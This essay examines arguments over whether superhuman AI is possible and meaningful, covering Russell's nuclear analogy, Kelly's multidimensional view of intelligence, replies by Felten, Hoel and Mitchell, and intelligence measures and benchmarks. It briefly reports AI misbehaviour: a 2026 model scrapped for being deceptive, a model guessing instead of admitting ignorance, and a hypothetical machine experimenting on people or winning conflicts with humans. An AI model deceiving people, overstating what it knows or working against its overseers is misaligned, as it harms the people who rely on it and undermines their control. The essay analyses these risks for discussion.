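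Some denials that a technology is possible have held. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines, and in the 250 years since, nobody has built one. Russell could reply that the conservation of energy rules these machines out, whereas no known law rules out superhuman AI. That is a good reply, but it limits the comparison to denials that no known law supports, and some of those have held too. Rutherford's own denial is one of them if read narrowly, since nobody has ever got useful power by firing protons at lithium the way Cockcroft and Walton did.

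So the precedent shows that a bet against human ingenuity can lose even when a physicist as good as Rutherford makes it, though not that such bets usually lose. Given the stakes, Russell's argument requires only a modest chance that the bet will lose.

The comparison with AI also depends on what people knew beforehand. Physicists in 1933 knew that atoms contained the energy, but not whether people could extract it. Thirty years earlier, Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde had found that radium stays slightly warmer than its surroundings, and physicists could later calculate the energy in a nucleus from its mass. The human brain is similar evidence for AI. In one way it is better evidence than radium was, because a brain is a working example of what people want to build, while radium only released energy at a rate nobody could control. But physicists knew roughly how much energy was available,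 and the brain provides no similar estimate of how far intelligence could go beyond the human level.

Rutherford once wrote to a friend that he slept soundly because, if anyone could set off a runaway release of atomic energy, it would have happened long ago on "this ancient planet". Frisch made a similar mistake in 1939, when he reasoned that a chain reaction couldn't work because there were still uranium deposits in the ground. But in 1972 French scientists discovered that uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon had run as natural reactors about two billion years earlier. A sceptic about human-level AI can't use this argument, because we already know that nature has produced human intelligence.

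Russell also writes that if AI needed just one more idea like Szilard's, superintelligence "could arrive quite suddenly", though he expected some breathing space because he thought it needed several such ideas. This conflates having an idea with building a working machine. Szilard's idea may have come in an afternoon, but the reactor needed an unexpected discovery in chemistry, a great deal of very pure material and a wartime budget. The delay between idea and machine could be much shorter in AI, where people can often test an idea on computers they already own.

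It can also be hard to tell when the crucial idea has arrived. Fermi had been splitting uranium for years before anyone noticed. In 2019, Russell thought AI still needed breakthroughs, including software that could read and understand books. Language models now do much of what he had in mind, and they are built on the transformer, which researchers at Google had published in 2017.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, also uses Szilard's story, along with an estimate Fermi made in 1939. Szilard worried that uranium might make a bomb possible and wanted physicists to keep their results secret. He asked Isidor Rabi, one of the three Americans who had sided with Rutherford in 1933, to raise the matter with Fermi. Fermi's first answer was "Nuts!" He explained that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, and when Rabi asked what he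 meant by remote, he said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it.

The exchange between Fermi and Rabi is a better precedent for Russell's purpose than Rutherford's speech, because it doesn't depend on the expert having been wrong. Fermi's estimate of ten per cent may have been sensible given the evidence he had, and Rabi would have been right to take it seriously even if uranium had turned out to be useless.

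## Kevin Kelly's argument: does "smarter than humans" mean anything?

In 2017, Kevin Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium, that intelligence has many dimensions and no single scale, so the phrase "smarter than humans" has no meaning. He thinks that people who worry about superhuman AI therefore can't say what they fear.

Kelly prefers to chart evolution as branching outwards from the first living things, with every living species on the rim, instead of as the old ladder with humans at the top, because cockroaches have been evolving for as long as humans have. He thinks there is no ladder of intelligence either. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, because each has its own mix of abilities. A squirrel, he says, can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other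 ways. Machines also have mixed abilities. Google's memory is far beyond ours, yet nobody calls Google a superhuman AI, because people do so many other things better. Kelly expects future machines to beat people on many dimensions, but "no one entity will do all we do better".

This prediction is hard to reconcile with the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, because the phrase could mean "better at everything people do". Kelly also lists some two dozen kinds of mind that people might build, including one "capable of creating a greater mind", and calling a mind "greater" implies that minds can be compared.

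Kelly would rather call such machines different than smarter. In *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (2015) he had already written that the most important ones would "think what we can't think". This is a sensible description of what people might gain from them, but it is not reassuring, since a machine whose goals conflict with a person's is just as dangerous if it wins by thinking in an alien way.

The claim about dimensions is the first of five "heresies" in the essay. The others are that human minds are not general-purpose and AI won't be either, that cost will limit attempts to reproduce human thought in other materials, that intelligence has limits, which may lie close to the human level, and that intelligence is only one ingredient of progress. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied soon afterwards in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* on the CITP Blog. He pointed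 out that all five heresies could be true and superintelligence could still exist, since a machine can outperform people without thinking like them or having unlimited intelligence. The fifth heresy suggests that progress would be slower than some people imagine, because nobody can cure cancer by reading and thinking alone. But the machine in Russell's cancer story does more than read and think, since it experiments on everybody.

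### What Russell accepts and what he rejects

Russell agrees with Kelly that intelligence has many dimensions. One person may be better at spatial reasoning and worse with people than another, so we can't rank all humans in strict order of intelligence, and he thinks this is even more true of machines. He regards talk of a "machine IQ" as misleading for the same reason. An IQ score is a useful summary of a person because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and nothing guarantees this for machines. But Russell rejects the inference that comparisons of intelligence are meaningless because there is no single scale.

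Russell's first reply is that a machine could exceed people on every relevant dimension. Such a machine would dominate people, since one system dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. We can recognise dominance without deciding which dimensions matter most. Felten had made the same point with baseball. A centre fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches and hit, and every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of these, so each is plainly a better player than he is.

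One of Felten's readers objected that people in baseball know which skills a centre fielder needs, while nobody has such a list for intelligence. The objection is fair, because a sceptic can always add another skill, and the longer the list, the harder it is for one person or machine to do at least as well as another on every item.

Russell calls dominance a "rather strong assumption" and says he doesn't need it. His second reply is that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees. Russell calls this "cold comfort to the chimpanzees", which survive only because people let them.

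Some invented scores out of ten show how this works:

| | Memory | Planning | Language | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 8 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Human | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Neither dominates the other. To rank them anyway, someone needs a single-scale measure, a rule that turns the four scores into one number, and this means choosing weights. Suppose memory gets a share *w* of the total weight and the other three abilities split the rest equally. The chimpanzee comes out ahead only if

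8*w* + (7/3)(1 − *w*) > 6*w* + 9(1 − *w*)

which means that *w* has to be more than 10/13, or about 77 percent. The exact threshold also depends on the units. If memory scores ran from 0 to 20 instead, so that the chimpanzee had 16 and the human 12, it would fall to 62.5 percent.

Kelly is right that the scores don't determine which weights to use. But hardly anyone would give memory 77 percent of the weight unless they were picking a team for a memory contest. And chimpanzees lose their forests whichever weights people choose.

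### Is the chimpanzee example true?

The claim about memory relies heavily on one young chimpanzee, Ayumu. Inoue and Matsuzawa (*Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, 2007) taught six chimpanzees the order of the numerals 1 to 9 on a touch screen. In their main test, five numerals appeared at scattered positions for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them, and the subject had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. The shortest duration is too short for the eyes to move around the screen. They compared Ayumu and his mother, Ai, with nine university students. The students and Ai did worse the more briefly they saw the numerals, and Ai scored below the students' average. Ayumu did about equally well at all three durations and clearly beat the students at the two shorter ones.

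Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, put Ayumu's accuracy at the fastest speed at about 79 percent. They noted that he had practised for many sessions, while the students had not practised at all. When they let two people practise, both matched him, though two people and one chimpanzee are a tiny sample. Read, Manrique and Walker (2021), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, cite another experiment in which people who had trained the way Ayumu did got 90 percent right, compared with his 80 percent.

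Read and colleagues doubt that the test measures working memory, the ability to hold things in mind while using them. From other evidence, they estimate that chimpanzees can hold about two items at once and humans about seven. At Bossou in Guinea, a quarter of the chimpanzees never learn to crack nuts, although they watch others do it every day. This may be because the task involves three items (an anvil, a nut and a hammer), which is more than they can hold in mind at once.

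So Russell's example is probably wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on it. If chimpanzees are better than humans at some mental task, they are still at our mercy, and Russell's point stands. If they aren't, humans are at least as good as chimpanzees at every mental task, and "smarter than a chimpanzee" has a meaning by even the strictest standard. Kelly's squirrel can replace the chimpanzee as an example of an animal that beats humans at something.

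### Does human power come from intelligence?

A better objection is that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because large numbers of people cooperate and build on what earlier generations worked out, not because each human is cleverer. A person who grew up alone in the forest, with no tools or language, would be little threat to chimpanzees. If the objection is right, a machine could be cleverer than any individual person and still be no match for humanity.

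Some evidence supports this. Read and colleagues describe a study that compared 105 German toddlers with 106 chimpanzees, most of them much older. The toddlers did better on tests of social understanding but no better on tests of how the physical world works. This suggests that skill at dealing with other people, which helps children learn from them, sets humans apart early in life. But that skill is itself a mental ability. Chimpanzees also live in groups, but they haven't built up anything like science. Culture seems to have multiplied an existing difference between human and chimpanzee minds.

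Machines could also have advantages in numbers and culture. Humans have to teach every child from the beginning. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, points out that people can copy an AI system along with everything it has learned, and that the copies can then pool what each learns.

The objection does show that the right comparison is with organised humanity, and Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence that way. They require a system to do better than large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks that people care about. As a minimum, it should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They fix the date because otherwise the experts could build a superintelligence to do the work. This definition is demanding but meaningful. It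 is also stricter than Russell's argument requires, because a system could fail to meet it and still be better than governments at achieving its objectives.

### Do abilities trade off?

Kelly predicts that no machine will do everything better than humans, because he thinks engineers can never optimise every dimension at once. He compares a mind that does everything to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs but none of them very well. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed this idea in The Intrinsic Perspective, using the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready. These show that an algorithm that does better than average on one class of problems must do worse on others. Hoel admits that the theorems cover all possible problems, including ones that never come up, so he relies on a looser principle that he thinks holds across evolution and engineering. No organism could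 be hardier than a tardigrade, breed faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas, and he thinks that no mind could be the best at everything either.

He may well be right about that, but it doesn't follow that humans are anywhere near the best possible compromise. One of Hoel's readers replied that the theorems don't stop humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. A blogger called Kaura made the case in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, which we wouldn't expect if improving one ability made the others worse. Brains also have to do many things unrelated to solving problems, such as surviving infections and keeping a body fed, and the designer of a machine could give those up in exchange for better problem solving. A machine might also switch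 between ways of thinking as the task required, so many of its trade-offs would be temporary.

Even in a real trade-off, the ability gained can be worth more than the one lost. According to Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans*, Matsuzawa speculated that our ancestors gave up a memory like Ayumu's in exchange for abilities such as language. If so, what they gained was much more valuable than the memory they lost.

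Hoel also expects specialists to outcompete any generalist. But a generalist can use specialists, as a person uses a calculator, so the outcome depends on who is better at choosing and directing them. In a later note, Hoel concedes that single AI systems can now do well at many tasks, and he expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

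### Mitchell's objection

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, thinks Russell has the wrong picture of intelligence. He imagines a machine with more general ability than any human, the speed and precision of a computer, and no common sense. In *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (2019), Mitchell doubts that these can go together. She argues that human intelligence is closely integrated, and that its supposed defects, such as emotions and irrational biases, may be part of what makes it general. She cites Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast. He answered "perhaps not", because people's neurons do rapid calculations all the time and this doesn't help anyone add up a grocery bill.

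Hofstadter was partly right. Language models run on hardware that does trillions of sums a second, yet they make mistakes in long multiplication when they work it out in words. But they can write and run a short program, which gives them fast arithmetic. So a machine can combine something like general ability with the computer's strengths, a combination Mitchell thought might be a myth. She said she couldn't prove her view, and she expected general AI to take "many decades, if not centuries".

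Her other claim is that a generally intelligent machine would have the common sense and values to restrain itself, because it would have developed them along with its intelligence by living in human society. This claim is about what a superhuman machine would want, so it assumes that the idea of such a machine makes sense. Russell's answer to Brooks also applies here, since a machine may understand perfectly well what people value and have no reason to care. The model that OpenAI scrapped in 2026 for being deceptive is slight evidence for his view, because deceiving people successfully requires understanding them well.

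### Attempts to measure intelligence on one scale

Researchers have tried to build the single scale that Kelly says doesn't exist. The most ambitious attempt is by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

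Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which can be a game, a puzzle or anything else that gives rewards and that a computer could simulate. V is the agent's expected total reward there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most. The sum runs over all computable environments. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is only one environment and a fairly complicated one. A crude program that only keeps a record of which actions led to rewards would score higher.

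Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no program can work out K in every case. The weights are a worse problem, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and no language is officially the correct one. As *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) explains, a language built around lists gives more weight to environments with lists in them, and one built around logical rules gives more weight to environments with rules. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that with a perverse enough choice of language, the theoretical agent that is supposed to have the highest possible score gets almost the lowest, and any program can score close to the highest. They conclude that the score, which Hutter helped invent, is "entirely subjective".

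They also proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. However stupidly an agent behaves, some possible environment rewards exactly that behaviour and punishes everything else. So no machine will ever be better than a human at every conceivable task, just as no human is better than a housefly at all of them.

This is the strongest support for Kelly's position, and it shows how much depends on Russell's word "relevant". But people and machines will only come into conflict in the actual world, where behaving like a housefly brings no advantage. The weights that matter to Russell depend on what works when goals conflict, so nobody can choose them, and nobody knows them in advance. They may also vary with the circumstances, so a machine might win a conflict fought over computer networks but lose one fought over its power cables. That makes it hard to say exactly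 when a machine has become dangerous, but the comparison can still be meaningful.

More practical scales work from test results. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into one number for each AI model. ProPakistani (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 ranked first out of 198 models in June 2026 with 161 points, one ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. A one-point lead means little given the margin of error, which ran from about 152 to 158 when Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154. Larger differences are informative, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, much as people do on IQ tests. Kelly wrote in 2017 that the AI experts he asked all agreed there were no metrics for intelligence. There is now at least a useful one for AI models, though it covers only what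 the benchmarks test.

### The uneven abilities of current models

A single number can hide large gaps in a model's abilities. Claude Fable 5 led one software-engineering benchmark by 20 points, but Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) put it second on a test of AI agents, with 45.0 percent against 49.6 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The margins of error overlap, so even that order is uncertain. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second in the world overall. On the firm's test of factual knowledge, the same model guessed on 59 percent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly instead of admitting that it didn't know.

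Kelly and Felten both predicted this sort of profile. Felten expected machines to overtake people gradually, on more and more dimensions, but he and Kelly disagreed about whether this would go on forever. For now, the gaps may give people some protection that a weighted average doesn't show. A weighted average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, but one bad step can ruin a long plan. If a machine gets each step right 95 percent of the time and can't notice its own mistakes, it will complete a fifty-step plan only about 8 percent of the time, however good the plan is.

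This protection lasts only while the machine is unreliable. If it got each step right 99.9 percent of the time, it would complete the whole task about 95 percent of the time. Companies are trying to make their models more reliable because customers want to hand over long tasks, and a machine that can finish a long task for a customer can also finish one that nobody wanted. Such a machine might still be worse than people at many things, just as humans are worse than squirrels at finding acorns.
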